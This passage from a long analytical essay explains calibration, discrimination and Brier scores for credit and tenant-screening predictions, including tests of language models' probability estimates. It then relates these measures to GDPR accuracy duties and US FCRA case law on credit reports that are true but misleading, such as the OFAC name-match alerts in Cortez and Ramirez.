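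Model C also has an AUC of 0.78, because it puts people in the same order and AUC depends only on that order. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of the ovarian cancer model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, but doctors who followed the new numbers would advise even women at extreme risk against the more extensive surgery.

This is awkward because researchers usually publish AUC. *Man and machine* (2026) reports AUCs of 0.64 to 0.73 for six tools that American courts use when deciding whether to release people before trial, and adds that very few studies of such tools report calibration. According to a review cited in *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), a measure of discrimination was reported for 63% of prediction models and a measure of calibration for only 36%. A court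 that asks for proof of a tool's accuracy will therefore often receive an AUC, which does not help it decide whether Ana's 50% should have been 30%.

### The Brier score

The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared distance between the probability and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower overall error is better, and it is zero only if a model gives 100% to every defaulter and 0% to every payer. In model A, each of the 200 defaulters adds 0.8² = 0.64 and each of the 800 payers adds 0.2² = 0.04, for an average of 0.16. The same calculation gives 0.13 for model B and 0.23 for model C. Model C sorts people much better than model A, but its overall error is larger.

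The score splits exactly into parts when everyone in a group has the same probability $p_b$. With $\bar{y}$ for the base rate:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(p_b - \bar{y}_b)^2}_{\text{calibration}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{y}_b - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{sorting}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The calibration part penalizes predicted percentages that don't match the observed default rates. The sorting part rewards finding groups whose default rates differ from the base rate. The uncertainty part depends only on how common defaults are, so no model can change it.

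| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share correct (50% cut-off) | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Brier score | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Calibration part (penalty) | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Sorting part (reward) | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Uncertainty part | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Comparing Brier scores from different populations makes little sense because the uncertainty part of the score depends on the base rate. Tiwari's final model scored 0.127 on the 2018 loans, slightly better than model B's 0.13, but defaults were rarer among those loans. Giving every borrower the 15.75% base rate would have scored 0.133. Tiwari's model improves on that by about 0.005, while model B improves on the equivalent guess for its own population by 0.03.

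### What a duty of accuracy could mean

All three companies could tell a court that their model is accurate. The company behind model A could show that it is right 80% of the time and that its probabilities match the default rate exactly. The company behind model C could show that no rival model has a higher AUC.

Model A is the statistical version of Hynes's blank credit report, while model C resembles a detailed report full of false figures. For a set of predictions, calibration is therefore the closest equivalent to Hynes's concept of freedom from misstatement, and discrimination is close to what he means by predictive accuracy.

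That suggests a division of labour. Ana's 90% from model C implies that nine in ten such applicants default, when five in ten do. An ordinary duty to correct false or misleading information could cover that, since counting would show the figure to be wrong. Her 20% from model A is true of the group it describes. The objection to model A is that it is a poor basis for choosing tenants, and the GDPR's separate requirement that data be adequate and relevant seems a better home for that objection than the accuracy duty. Courts need not draw the line there. Under the purpose test in *Nowak*, one could say that landlords buy scores in order to tell applicants apart, and that a score which can't do this is inaccurate for its purpose. (The EU AI Act's "appropriate level of accuracy" is wide enough to cover either property.)

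### Scores that only rank

A credit score only ranks people, so there is no default rate to compare it with. FICO, the company behind the best-known score, says it did not design the score to give a "specific, fixed estimate of credit risk", but it does claim that at any one time people with higher scores will repay more often than people with lower ones. Anyone with the repayment data can test that claim, and AUC is the natural measure.

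In the Cleveland Fed's *Your Credit Score Is a Ranking, Not a Score* (2010), Yuliya Demyanyk explained that lenders need both the score and a table that converts each score into odds of repayment. In an illustration from FICO, ten people with a score of 660 repay for every one who does not, a default rate of about 9%. The table can be miscalibrated, but the score can't be until someone attaches a meaning to it.

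If the company selling Model C removed the percent signs and sold the same numbers as 30, 60 and 90 "risk points", the calibration error would disappear. This is odd, because the model would not have changed and many landlords would still read 90 points as 90%. A company could use this change to avoid any duty to calibrate. Under the purpose test, a court could judge the points as a level of risk if the company knows that its customers treat them that way. The argument is weaker against FICO, which tells lenders that the odds change and that lenders should check their own models.

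Employers use scores of this kind too. In *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, a 2026 class action under the FCRA, two job applicants allege that a hiring platform scores people from 0 to 5 on their "likelihood of success". If the scores only rank applicants, we can test them by checking whether 4s succeed more often than 3s. "Likelihood of success" seems to mean more than a ranking, but testing that would require knowing what counts as success (an offer, or a good review after a year?) and what share of the 4s should achieve it. An applicant would have to find out what her score of 2 meant before she could show that it is inaccurate.

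### Kept up to date

A table that converts scores into odds can become wrong within two years of being compiled. Demyanyk reports that mortgages made in 2008 to people with scores of 700 performed like mortgages made in 2006 to people with scores of 670. Lenders who accepted people with 750 or more on another score, VantageScore, could expect 0.8% of their loans to default in 2003. With the same cut-off, the default rate was 1.6% in 2006 to 2008, and lenders would have needed a cut-off of 810 to return to 0.8%.

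The ranking held up much better. Demyanyk found that subprime borrowers with higher scores had fewer serious arrears in each of the three years she examined, although arrears rose every year at every score level. Breeden and Parker (2009) likewise concluded that most standard credit scores had kept ranking people correctly through recent crises but had generally failed to predict the odds of default. One would expect this if a recession makes nearly everyone riskier but leaves the riskiest people at the bottom of the ranking.

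Drift can make a table overstate or understate risk. FICO found that repayment at a given score peaked in the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments paid out stimulus money and lenders eased their terms. A lender using a table from 2019 would then have overstated every applicant's risk. In 2008 an old table understated risk, and lenders lost money as a result. People like Ana are therefore most likely to have a complaint about an outdated table when repayment is improving.

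The GDPR's duty to keep personal data up to date "where necessary" means replacing an address when the person moves, and it can reasonably be read to mean recalibrating a score. Suppose half of the people with Ana's score defaulted when the company built its table, and three in ten do now. The 50% in her file is then out of date, much like an old address, even though nothing about Ana has changed.

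The EDPS guidance supports this reading by treating drift under the principle of accuracy. Its example is a credit-scoring model trained on loans from a stable economy and then used during a crisis with high inflation and unemployment. The remedies it lists include monitoring the incoming data and retraining the model, either on a fixed schedule or when performance drops. The ICO also tells organisations to check for drift and to set retraining thresholds in advance. If the skills a job needs change every two years, the ICO expects the employer to reassess its CV-scoring model at least that often.

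The EDPS says that failing to test an AI system can lead to inaccurate personal data, and a percentage that no longer matches the default rate is a good example. Both regulators do distinguish the accuracy of personal data from the performance of an AI system, so there is some force in the objection that their advice about drift might concern only the system. A more useful limit is that personal data must be kept up to date only "where necessary". A bank that uses a customer's score to set her credit limit every month has a reason to update it, but a landlord who refused somebody in 2024 and keeps the score only to show why does not.

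Recalibration replaces a model's predicted probabilities but keeps people in the same order, so it is an easy fix when the ranking still works. Changing model C's 30%, 60% and 90% to 5%, 25% and 50% turns it into model B. Its ECE falls from 0.31 to zero and its Brier score from 0.23 to 0.13, while its AUC stays at 0.78. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about tools that predict violence, points out that the standard recalibration methods preserve the order and so cannot improve a tool's ability to separate people. If the model ranks the wrong people highest, the company has to build a better one.

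Tiwari's study of loan defaults shows how much simple recalibration can help. Because relatively few loans defaulted, the training procedure gave defaults extra weight, which pushes every probability upwards. On the 2018 loans, the raw probabilities had an ECE of 0.286 and a Brier score of 0.216, much worse than giving every borrower the base rate. Recalibration cut these to 0.059 and 0.127. The remaining calibration error of about six percentage points is probably partly due to drift, because the default rate was 23.1% for the 2017 loans and 15.75% for the 2018 loans.

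Recalibration also requires recent outcomes from the population being scored. *Cross-Course Generalizability of SRL-Aligned Predictive Models Using Digital Learning Traces* (2026) tested models built to predict which students were at risk in one university course on a course at another university, where far fewer students were at risk. The models overestimated the risk there, even after recalibration. A company predicting default within a year also faces a delay, since its newest complete outcomes belong to people it scored at least a year ago. No legal duty could require predictions to be perfectly calibrated today, and the GDPR requires only "every reasonable step".

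### Asking a language model

Landlords, doctors and employers can now get a probability by describing a person to a general-purpose language model instead of using a purpose-built one. Researchers often obtain the number in a way that makes its meaning unclear. For example, *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) asked a model to answer with one word if a patient was likely to survive 90 days and another if not. The risk score was the probability of the second word divided by the combined probability of both. As the paper notes, this does not make the score a calibrated risk of death. It measures how strongly the model favours one word over the other, and data on patients' outcomes is needed to establish how that relates to their risk of dying.

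In *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025), Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested four language models on 31 datasets from fields such as social surveys, finance and medicine. They converted as many as 1,000 rows of each dataset into text, asked a multiple-choice question about an outcome that the text left out, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer. They also asked the models to predict other columns, which brought the total to 316 prediction tasks. The models were given no labelled examples of the tasks.

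The median AUC was 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.71 for Llama-3.1-8B, so the models ranked people and cases moderately well. Their median ECEs were 0.24 and 0.17. For many datasets, the probabilities were consistently too high or consistently too low across the whole range, so the models often behaved like model C, with a useful ranking but the wrong scale. Ren and colleagues also found that 81% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's AUC was between tasks within the same dataset. Evidence that a language model predicts missed payments well is therefore weak evidence that it predicts evictions well, even for the same tenants.

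*Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) tested GPT-4.1's estimates of the chance that a learner would get the next step of a problem right, and found both calibration and discrimination poor. With little context, the estimates were too high by 0.325 on average and the AUC was 0.53. More context improved the AUC slightly, to 0.57, but raised the average overestimate to 0.468. Repeated runs gave similar estimates, with correlations of about 0.77, so a company's proof that its system is consistent would be weak evidence in court that its predictions are accurate.

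These are older models, and newer ones can do better. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked current models whether cancer drug trials would reach completion. Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini had Brier scores between 0.101 and 0.130, against 0.193 for always giving the base rate. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials and scored 0.223, worse than the base rate, but recalibration improved its score to 0.148. The predictions were about trials, not people. The paper audits how far such forecasts rest on leaked or remembered results, so these scores may overstate the models' forecasting ability.

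A purpose-built model is not automatically calibrated either. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) reports a model that ranked users well, scoring 0.823 on a metric related to the AUC, but overestimated everyone's chances because only 12.1% of users had the predicted event and nobody had recalibrated the model. Calibration errors can be small when developers do recalibrate. The credit model in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) had an ECE between 0.021 and 0.047 on data about home-equity credit lines. Anyone who replaces such a model with a chatbot's estimate should have to show that the chatbot's percentages are also well calibrated.

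### How well can anyone measure calibration?

Writing a maximum ECE into the law would be a mistake, because the figure depends heavily on choices the company makes.

Most models don't give large groups of people exactly the same probability, so evaluators have to group similar probabilities into bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that wide bins can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a company predicts a 25% chance of default for 300 people and a 50% chance for another 200, and 35% of each group default. The predictions are 10 points too low for the first group and 15 points too high for the second. If all 500 people are in one bin, the average prediction and the default rate are both 35%, so the measured calibration error is zero.

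Narrow bins contain too few people to check calibration reliably. If the true default rate among 200 people is 50%, chance will often produce as few as 93 defaults or as many as 107, so a gap of three or four points in Ana's group would be no evidence against model B. The same would be true of an 11-point gap in a bin of 20 people.

Gopalan and Hu give a starker example, in which half of people always default and the other half never do. A model that gives everybody 50% has an ECE of zero. If the model instead gives 50.1% to those who default and 49.9% to those who don't, its predictions barely change and it now separates the two groups perfectly, but its ECE rises to 0.499. When ECE is calculated with bins of equal width, the result depends on the number of bins. An odd number puts both probabilities in the middle bin, so the error is zero, while an even number puts a boundary at 50%, so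 the error is 0.499.

One better measure, discussed by Gopalan and Hu, is smooth calibration error, which changes only slightly when the predictions change slightly. Its main drawback is that it does not extend to outcomes with more than two possibilities, which doesn't matter for a question like whether a borrower will default. But *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) concludes that it is not clear how to choose the best of the many ways to estimate calibration error when data is limited.

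These problems do not excuse large errors. The crudest check, which needs no bins, is to add up the probabilities and compare the total with the number of events. Model C fails this check because its probabilities add up to 510 and there were 200 events. GPT-4.1's estimates of what learners can do would fail it too. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that developers always publish a plot of predicted against observed rates, which allows a finer check. A table works too, if each row shows the probability given, the number of people who received it and the number who defaulted. A judge could read the table without knowing what an ECE is, and Ana could look up the row for 50%.

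## True statements that mislead: the credit reporting cases

Suppose the eviction suit in Ana's file really was hers, but her landlord withdrew it a week later and the file omits the withdrawal. The entry is true, but another landlord who reads it will probably believe something false, such as that a court ordered her out.

American courts often used to side with the credit reporting agency when a report was true but misleading. In 1978 a federal court in Connecticut considered a report that a man had declared bankruptcy. The report did not mention that he had withdrawn his petition and repaid his debts in full, but the court found it accurate. Under this reading, which lawyers call technical accuracy, a report is accurate if nothing in it is false. Nearly every federal appeals court now rejects that reading and also counts a true report as inaccurate if it is materially misleading, which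 means that it is likely to affect a decision wrongly because of what it leaves out or implies.

The technical accuracy defense rested on a weak precedent. In a 1973 Georgia case, a job applicant's lie detector test revealed that he had smoked marijuana, and a different employer later fired him after a credit report mentioned it. He admitted it was true, and the court dismissed his claim against the agency. In *Koropoulos v. Credit Bureau, Inc.* (1984), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., pointed out that this report had misled nobody, although later courts had cited the case to excuse reports that did.

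### Two codes

Patricia Alexander refused to pay her landlord for repairs and cleaning after she moved out. James Okubo gave his share of the rent to his roommate, whose cheque to the landlord bounced. Rentcheck, which had guaranteed the landlords against such losses, paid them and asked the tenants for the money. When they refused, it reported them to Uni-Check, a service that warned shops and banks about risky customers. After Uni-Check gave both tenants a "Code 4", shops turned down their cheques, and several banks would not let Okubo open an account.

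The plaintiffs won on this point in *Alexander v. Moore & Associates, Inc* (1982), in the US District Court for the District of Hawaii. Uni-Check's contract with its clients described its information as being about dishonoured cheques, cancelled credit cards and similar experiences, so a shopkeeper who received a Code 4 would assume that the customer wrote bad cheques. Uni-Check knew from the start that the real cause was a tenancy dispute. It could have used a different code for such disputes, such as a "Code 7", and it already made that distinction when banks enquired.

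To explain why literal truth was not enough, Judge Fong imagined an agency that reports a person as "involved" in a credit card scam without adding that he was one of the victims. Courts have often quoted this example, and a similar case arose later. Justia's *Twumasi-Ankrah v. Checkr, Inc* (2020) summarizes a Sixth Circuit ruling on a driver, fired by Uber, who complained that a background check counted a hit-and-run against him although a police report treated him as the victim. The trial court dismissed his claim because he had not shown that anything in the background check was literally false, and the appeals court revived it. JD Supra's *Sixth Circuit Adopts "Inaccurate or Misleading" Standard* reports that one of the three judges thought the driver had stated a claim "albeit barely". Another agreed that misleading information could support a claim but dissented because he thought the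 driver had not plausibly alleged that the background check was misleading or that misleading information had led Uber to fire him.

Fong also proposed a balancing test, under which an agency must do more to clarify an entry the more misleading it is and the easier the missing facts are to get. The agency need not do a burdensome search to correct a false impression that hardly matters.

The D.C. Circuit adopted this test in 1984. George Koropoulos had borrowed about $2,035 from a bank in 1976 and defaulted. The bank wrote off the loan and sent it to a collection company. He had repaid it in full by November 1977. Four years later, lenders began refusing him credit. His file at the credit bureau showed the loan as "I9" with a balance of zero. The bureau used a 9 for any loan that the lender had written off, sent to a collector or sued over, and for any borrower who had disappeared.

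The trial judge held that the code was accurate because the loan fitted the bureau's definition. An expert for Koropoulos swore that lenders would read the code to mean that Koropoulos never repaid, but the judge thought this testimony irrelevant. The appeals court held that it was highly relevant and sent the case back.

Both codes are more like scores than records of a missed payment, because each replaced several different histories with one symbol. Calling a score accurate just because the formula produced it from correct entries repeats the trial judge's reasoning about the I9. The appeals court overruled him, focusing on what readers would take the symbol to mean.

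### Incomplete and imprecise reports

Koropoulos also objected to the bureau's practice of putting all bad debts under one code, even if no reader drew a false conclusion from it. The D.C. Circuit was more cautious about this objection. A lender who sees a vague code knows he lacks information and can ask the applicant, but a lender who believes something false has no reason to ask. The court still thought some distinctions were too basic to omit. For example, a 1970 congressional report on the Act had said that agencies must distinguish ordinary bankruptcy from a plan under which a wage earner repays debts over time.

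The Fifth Circuit's *Sepulvado v. CSC Credit Services, Inc.* (1998) took a narrower view. Sheree and Edward Sepulvado lost their home to foreclosure in 1988 and still owed $12,333 after the lender sold it. They rented for more than six years, waiting for the foreclosure to drop off their credit reports, and then applied for a new mortgage. The old debt had been transferred to a new holder in March 1994, and CSC, a credit bureau, listed it as "assigned" on that date. Another company changed this to an "open date" of March 1994 when it reformatted CSC's entry. The mortgage lender concluded that the couple had borrowed $12,333 in 1994 and never made a payment, and rejected their application.

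The trial judge ruled for the Sepulvados because CSC could easily have added where the debt came from. The appeals court reversed, reasoning that a lender should have understood from the word "assigned" that the debt was older than the date. CSC's entry was incomplete, but the court did not find it misleading.

Although the couple lost, other courts have adopted the *Sepulvado* test. Under the test, an entry is inaccurate if it is plainly wrong, or if it misleads readers so seriously that one would expect it to count against the person when lenders decide. The court's example of a misleading entry came from an earlier case, in which a bureau had marked an account "litigation pending" without saying that it was the consumer who had sued the creditor.

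Small errors do not meet this test. *When Is a Data Furnisher's Reporting Considered "Accurate" Under the FCRA?* (Hodges, 2026) describes a March 2026 ruling by a federal court in Illinois about a company that had bought a consumer's debt. The company reported the day it bought the debt as the account's opening date. It dated the first missed payment to the end of the billing cycle instead of the due date, a difference of five days according to *District court holds five-day delinquency date discrepancy not actionable under FCRA* (Orrick, 2026). The court found the opening date accurate because the company opened its own account that day. It found that the dates showed, at most, "mere imprecision" that would not change a lender's decision.

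### The narrow reading survives until 2020

Kathleen Pedro's parents fell ill and added her to their credit card account as an authorised user, so that she could shop for them. She was not liable for the debt. They died in 2014, the account went into default, and her Equifax credit score fell by more than 100 points. When the bureaus removed the account from her report, the score recovered. She sued, claiming that listing it there implied that she owed the money.

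Pedro lost in the Eleventh Circuit's *Kathleen Pedro v. EFX, et al* (2017), where she had alleged only a wilful violation and so had to show that the bureau broke the law knowingly or recklessly. Under a 2007 Supreme Court decision, a company is not reckless if it follows a mistaken reading of the Act that is not objectively unreasonable. The Eleventh Circuit thought that the better reading required reports to be both true and not misleading. But several trial courts had required only technical accuracy, so TransUnion, the bureau still in the case, could reasonably have relied on that reading.

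The headline of a law firm's memo on the case, Hunton & Williams' *Eleventh Circuit Holds FCRA Only Requires Agencies to Report* (2017), overstates the court's holding. The memo itself explains the decision correctly and concludes that the decision supports agencies that rely on technical accuracy.

The Eleventh Circuit withdrew that support three years later, when it held in *Erickson v. First Advantage Background Services Corp* (2020) that a report must be both factually correct and unlikely to mislead. An agency in Florida or Georgia would now struggle to call the narrow reading reasonable.

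### An omitted repayment plan

Jeffrey Chaitoff lost his job in 2016 and fell at least six months behind on his mortgage. In April 2017 Ocwen, which handled his loan, offered him a trial plan. If he made three reduced payments on time, Ocwen would lower his monthly payment and treat his account as up to date. He made all three, but under the plan's terms Ocwen put the money towards his oldest missed payments, so he still counted as behind in May, June and July. Experian's report showed him as delinquent until August 2017 and did not mention the plan. A lender later refused him a mortgage, citing information in the report.

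In *Jeffrey Chaitoff v. Experian Information Solutions* (2023), the Seventh Circuit found that the reported delinquencies were accurate "beyond any doubt" but that the report was inaccurate because it omitted the borrower's payment plan. The court asked readers to imagine two debtors with identical records of late payment, one of whom had completed such a plan. Only that debtor can show that she is able to pay on time, and a lender who doesn't know about the plan can't tell them apart. In a 2018 Eleventh Circuit case, by contrast, a bank had reported that a borrower was not paying as agreed but added that the borrower was paying under a partial payment agreement. The court found that this was not misleading.

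Experian still won part of the case. It could not have known about the plan before Chaitoff complained, and it had no reason to distrust Ocwen, so its original procedures were reasonable. After he sent Experian letters about the plan, it only asked Ocwen to confirm the old entries, and a jury could find that careless.

### "Maximum"

The main textual argument for the broader rule is that Congress required "maximum possible accuracy", not just accuracy. The Seventh Circuit thought that letting agencies omit important facts would reduce this requirement to "minimal technical accuracy". The *Erickson* court reached the same result using a dictionary that defined accuracy as freedom from mistake, and mistake as including a misunderstanding of what something means.

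The best textual argument against the consumers is that the Act mentions "completeness" or "incomplete" information in other sections but not in this one, which suggests that Congress meant to leave omissions out. The D.C. Circuit answered that Congress added the accuracy requirement too late to match its wording to the rest. The Seventh Circuit relied on the correction section, which requires agencies to fix items that are "inaccurate or incomplete". Neither answer is conclusive, but the Act's purpose supports the consumers, because a lender who wrongly believes that Koropoulos never repaid will refuse him credit whether the belief came from a false entry or a true one.

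The agencies' other arguments are economic. CDIA (2009), testimony by the credit bureaus' trade association, argues that more than 18,000 companies supply data to the bureaus voluntarily and may stop if the law burdens them too heavily, which would leave lenders knowing less about everyone. But in *Alexander* and *Koropoulos* the agency only had to pass on a clarifying fact it already had, so neither ruling required anyone to supply more data. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' brief *Pedro vs Equifax TransUnion* (2016) contends that a technical accuracy defence would itself damage the American economy.

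Hunton & Williams raise a better objection, that the narrow rule has clear boundaries while what counts as misleading is more subjective, since a report could always include another helpful fact. The courts have answered by limiting the broader rule in three ways. The false impression must be serious enough to affect decisions, a reasonable reader must be likely to form it, and the agency is liable only if it was careless. In *Chaitoff*, the cost of finding the missing fact matters only to whether the agency was careless, whereas Fong had weighed it together with how misleading the entry was. *Chaitoff*'s approach is better because that cost does not affect how accurate the report is.

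### Who is reading?

Marissa Bibbs and two other borrowers stopped paying their student loans, and their lenders closed the accounts and transferred the debts. TransUnion's reports then showed each account as closed, with a balance of zero and the status "Account 120 Days Past Due". The borrowers argued that a reader would think they still owed overdue payments to their old lenders. TransUnion wanted the court to judge the entry by how a reasonable creditor would understand it, while the borrowers worried that a small landlord with no experience of credit reports could misread it.

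In *Bibbs v. Trans Union LLC* (2022), the Third Circuit adopted a "reasonable reader" standard because the Act lets employers, insurers and landlords use reports too. This reader need not be an expert but does read the whole report. The borrowers lost because nobody can be behind on a closed account with nothing owing, so a reasonable reader would understand the past-due status as historical. The court added that the reports could perhaps have been clearer, and that the idea of maximum accuracy is "an elusive one" here.

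In *Erickson*, the court considered a slightly different reader, the person for whom the agency prepared the report. Little League, the youth baseball organisation, had ordered a search of sex-offender records that in some states matched names only, and it knew that it had to check any match itself. The court asked how a client with that knowledge would understand the result. It was not enough that "some user somewhere could possibly squint at a report" and think badly of its subject. For a tenant-screening company, the two standards should usually lead to the same result, because its reports go to landlords, who know what a default is but may know nothing about how probabilities are calculated.

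Judges sometimes disagree about whether a credit file is clear in context. Tamara Frazier settled her mortgage by selling her home in January 2016. Equifax's file gave that date and a zero balance, but also listed her as at least 90 days late on eight dates, the last in July 2020. In the Seventh Circuit's *Tamara Frazier v. Equifax Information Services, LLC* (2024), two judges thought this could not mislead a reader who saw the whole file. Judge Hamilton dissented and would have let the case go forward because he saw substantial evidence that Equifax had failed to correct false information.

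The courts also disagree about whether to consider evidence of how lenders read an entry. The D.C. Circuit treated an expert's account of how lenders read a code as a reason to hold a trial. The Third Circuit decided *Bibbs* on the documents alone and refused the borrowers' request to gather evidence about how creditors understood the entry. The D.C. Circuit's approach seems better for scores. Most judges can tell what "account closed" means to a landlord, but it would take a survey to find out whether landlords read "90 risk points" as a 90% risk.

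### When the false impression is a score

Pedro's credit report correctly described her as an authorised user of the account, and TransUnion argued that lenders would understand from this that she did not owe the debt. Rosenbaum, one of the three judges, was not satisfied with this in her separate opinion in *Kathleen N. Pedro v. Transunion LLC*. The account had lowered Pedro's score by more than 100 points, although it was weak evidence of her own creditworthiness, and nothing in the report appeared to show this effect. Rosenbaum suggested giving two scores, one with and one without accounts for which the person is not liable. She agreed that Pedro's claim failed because it alleged only a wilful violation, so no court has had to act on her suggestion.

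The court in *Bibbs* took a harder line, reasoning in a footnote that lenders could rely on the borrowers' scores even if the disputed status lowered them, because the reports were accurate.

The borrowers in *Bibbs* had missed payments, while Pedro's score fell because of her parents' default, so both judges could be right about their own cases. However, the footnote does not address how scoring formulas treat an old status. A reasonable reader sees that an account is closed and ignores the words "past due", but a formula uses whichever fields its designers chose. If it counted the old status as a current debt, the score would contain an error that no reasonable reader would make. A lender who sees only the score could not catch that error by reading the report as a whole.

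### The circuits today

Consumers can rely on the broader rule almost everywhere. Besides the appeals courts in the cases above, the Fourth Circuit adopted it in 2001 and the Ninth in 2009, and the Second Circuit states the *Sepulvado* test as settled law in *Lensendro v. TransUnion LLC*. The First Circuit has treated "inaccurate" as meaning essentially the same as "incomplete or inaccurate". The Eighth Circuit's position is less clear. Its June 2026 decision in the case of Austin Fraase and his twin involved a plainly false entry and depended on whether the agency had been careful.

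Recent rulings have also tightened the law by requiring that an error be "objectively and readily verifiable". The Second Circuit applied this requirement in 2023 to disputes over whether a debt was valid, and the Eleventh (2024), Fourth and Fifth (2025) and Tenth Circuits have since adopted it. In the Tenth Circuit's *Ward v. National Credit Systems, Inc*, a man's daughter had rented a flat in his name and left rent unpaid. A jury awarded him $500,000 against the debt collector that reported the debt as his. The appeals court overturned the award in July 2026 because the collector had no objective way to check whether he had known about the lease.

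The Tenth Circuit noted that a consumer can instead show that a report is so incomplete that it is materially misleading, but it didn't explain how the two tests fit together. The sensible reading is that the omitted fact, such as the withdrawal of a suit, must be easy to verify, while the omission's effect on readers remains a matter of judgment.

Ten days later the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of a woman's claim against Experian over a mortgage that her bankruptcy had discharged (Illinois State Bar Association, *Sykes v. Experian Information Solutions, Inc*, 2026). Experian still showed a past-due balance and a large future payment, but it also reported the discharge.

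### The test in four steps

The cases add up to a test that one can apply to any entry:

1. Is the statement false? If so, it is inaccurate, unless the error is too small to matter.
2. If it is true, what would a reasonable reader conclude from the whole report, and is that conclusion false?
3. Could one expect the false conclusion to turn a decision against the person?
4. Could the agency have known, at a cost that was reasonable given the likely harm?

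The first three steps determine whether a report is inaccurate, and the fourth determines whether the agency owes damages for it. The Sepulvados and Bibbs lost at the second step. Chaitoff met the first three but not the fourth for the period before he complained.

The withdrawn suit against Ana is a strong case. The entry is true, but a landlord would probably conclude that she had lost in court, and many landlords would refuse her for that. The company could have found the withdrawal in the same court records as the suit. If the court's website never showed the withdrawal, the company would probably owe her nothing until she pointed it out. Step two also depends on why the landlord withdrew. If Ana was months behind and paid up that week, a reader would be right to conclude that she has had trouble with rent.

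Suppose that only 30% of the applicants given a 50% chance of default actually default. The company can say that its statement is true because its model did calculate 50%. But an ordinary landlord who reads "50% likely to default within a year" will conclude that about half of such tenants default, which is false. This error would not change the decision of a landlord who refuses anybody above 25%, but a landlord whose limit is 40% would refuse Ana at 50% and accept her at 30%. Since the test is what one could expect of readers in general, a gap of 20 points should be enough.

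None of these cases involved a probability, so this argument extends them beyond their facts. Even if a court accepted it, the fourth step would protect some companies whose scores are badly calibrated. A company in its first year, with no defaults to count yet, could build its model carefully and give Ana the same wrong 50% without being liable to her.

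## Guesses labelled as guesses, and guesses stated as facts

In March 2005 Sandra Cortez, a 60-year-old from Chicago with a credit score of about 760, went to a Subaru dealership in Colorado to buy a car. She had downloaded her credit report and found nothing odd in it. The version that TransUnion sent to the dealership had eight extra entries, each headed "OFAC ADVISOR ALERT – INPUT NAME MATCHES NAME ON THE OFAC DATABASE".

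OFAC, the Office of Foreign Assets Control, is the part of the US Treasury that keeps a list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. The woman on the list was Sandra Cortes Quintero, a Colombian born in 1971. According to the Third Circuit's *Sandra Cortez v. Trans Union, LLC* (2010), the finance manager had never seen such an alert. He asked Cortez whether she had ever lived abroad and told her he would have to check with the FBI. She had arrived at about one o'clock and was still waiting at five. That evening the dealership decided she was "probably" not the woman on the list and let her have the car.

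Cortez then spent months trying to get rid of the alerts. TransUnion's staff told her that her report contained none, because the copies it gave to consumers left them out. The alerts were still there when the dealership ordered a new report in June, and when she applied to rent a flat a year later.

The alert was in effect a prediction. TransUnion had inferred from their similar names that two women might be the same person, and had printed the inference as if it were a record.

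### From "match" to "potential match"

TransUnion began selling the alerts in 2002 to lenders, who risk heavy fines and even prison if they deal with people on the list. It sent only the applicant's name to a company called Accuity, whose software compared it with the list. TransUnion's own file also held Cortez's date of birth and middle name, and neither matched the woman on the list. TransUnion's lawyers had concluded that the Fair Credit Reporting Act didn't cover the alerts.

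A jury awarded Cortez $50,000 for her losses and $750,000 in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $100,000. On appeal TransUnion argued that its report had been accurate because "match" connotes "possible match". The Third Circuit disagreed. The dealership had asked about one customer and received a warning on her report, so it would naturally assume the warning was about her, and the wording did not describe the match as only possible. The court added that maximum possible accuracy "requires more than merely allowing for the possibility of accuracy", and that TransUnion could have compared the two women's dates of birth.

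The court criticised both the wording and the lack of checking. In November 2010, three months after the ruling, TransUnion changed "match" to "potential match". It also tightened the software, for example by later removing "synonyms" such as Cortes for Cortez, but it continued to compare only names until 2013.

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez went with his wife to buy a Nissan in Dublin, California. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Sergio Ramirez v. Transunion LLC* (2020), a salesman told him that he was on "a terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. TransUnion's alert listed two men, one born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, although the same report showed that Ramirez was born in 1976. He cancelled a family holiday abroad because he feared what the alert might lead to.

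The trial record, which the parties reprinted for the Supreme Court in a *Joint Appendix* (2021), shows that a better check was available. A separate screening that the dealership ran the same day returned "No match found", and Experian also reported that Ramirez's name did not match the list. In the same record, TransUnion's lawyers said that Ramirez's report still had the old wording because the dealership received the data on an outdated form from 1994, without TransUnion's knowledge.

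Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had asked for their own files between January and July 2011 and received a letter saying their names were a potential match. One page of the class list contained only women named Maria Hernandez. During those seven months, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the class members to potential lenders. The jury awarded the class more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit reduced to about $40 million.

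### What the 0.5% measures

The Ninth Circuit wrote that TransUnion's changes had lowered its false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. It noted in the same passage that TransUnion could not show that a single alert had been right. These statements can both be true.

The 5% and 0.5% figures come from testimony about the "hit rate", which Michael O'Connell, the executive who launched the product, defined as the percentage of potential matches delivered. TransUnion used the lower figure in the same way in a February 2011 letter to the Treasury, which said that fewer than 0.5% of searches produced a potential match. Neither figure is based on checking which alerts were right.

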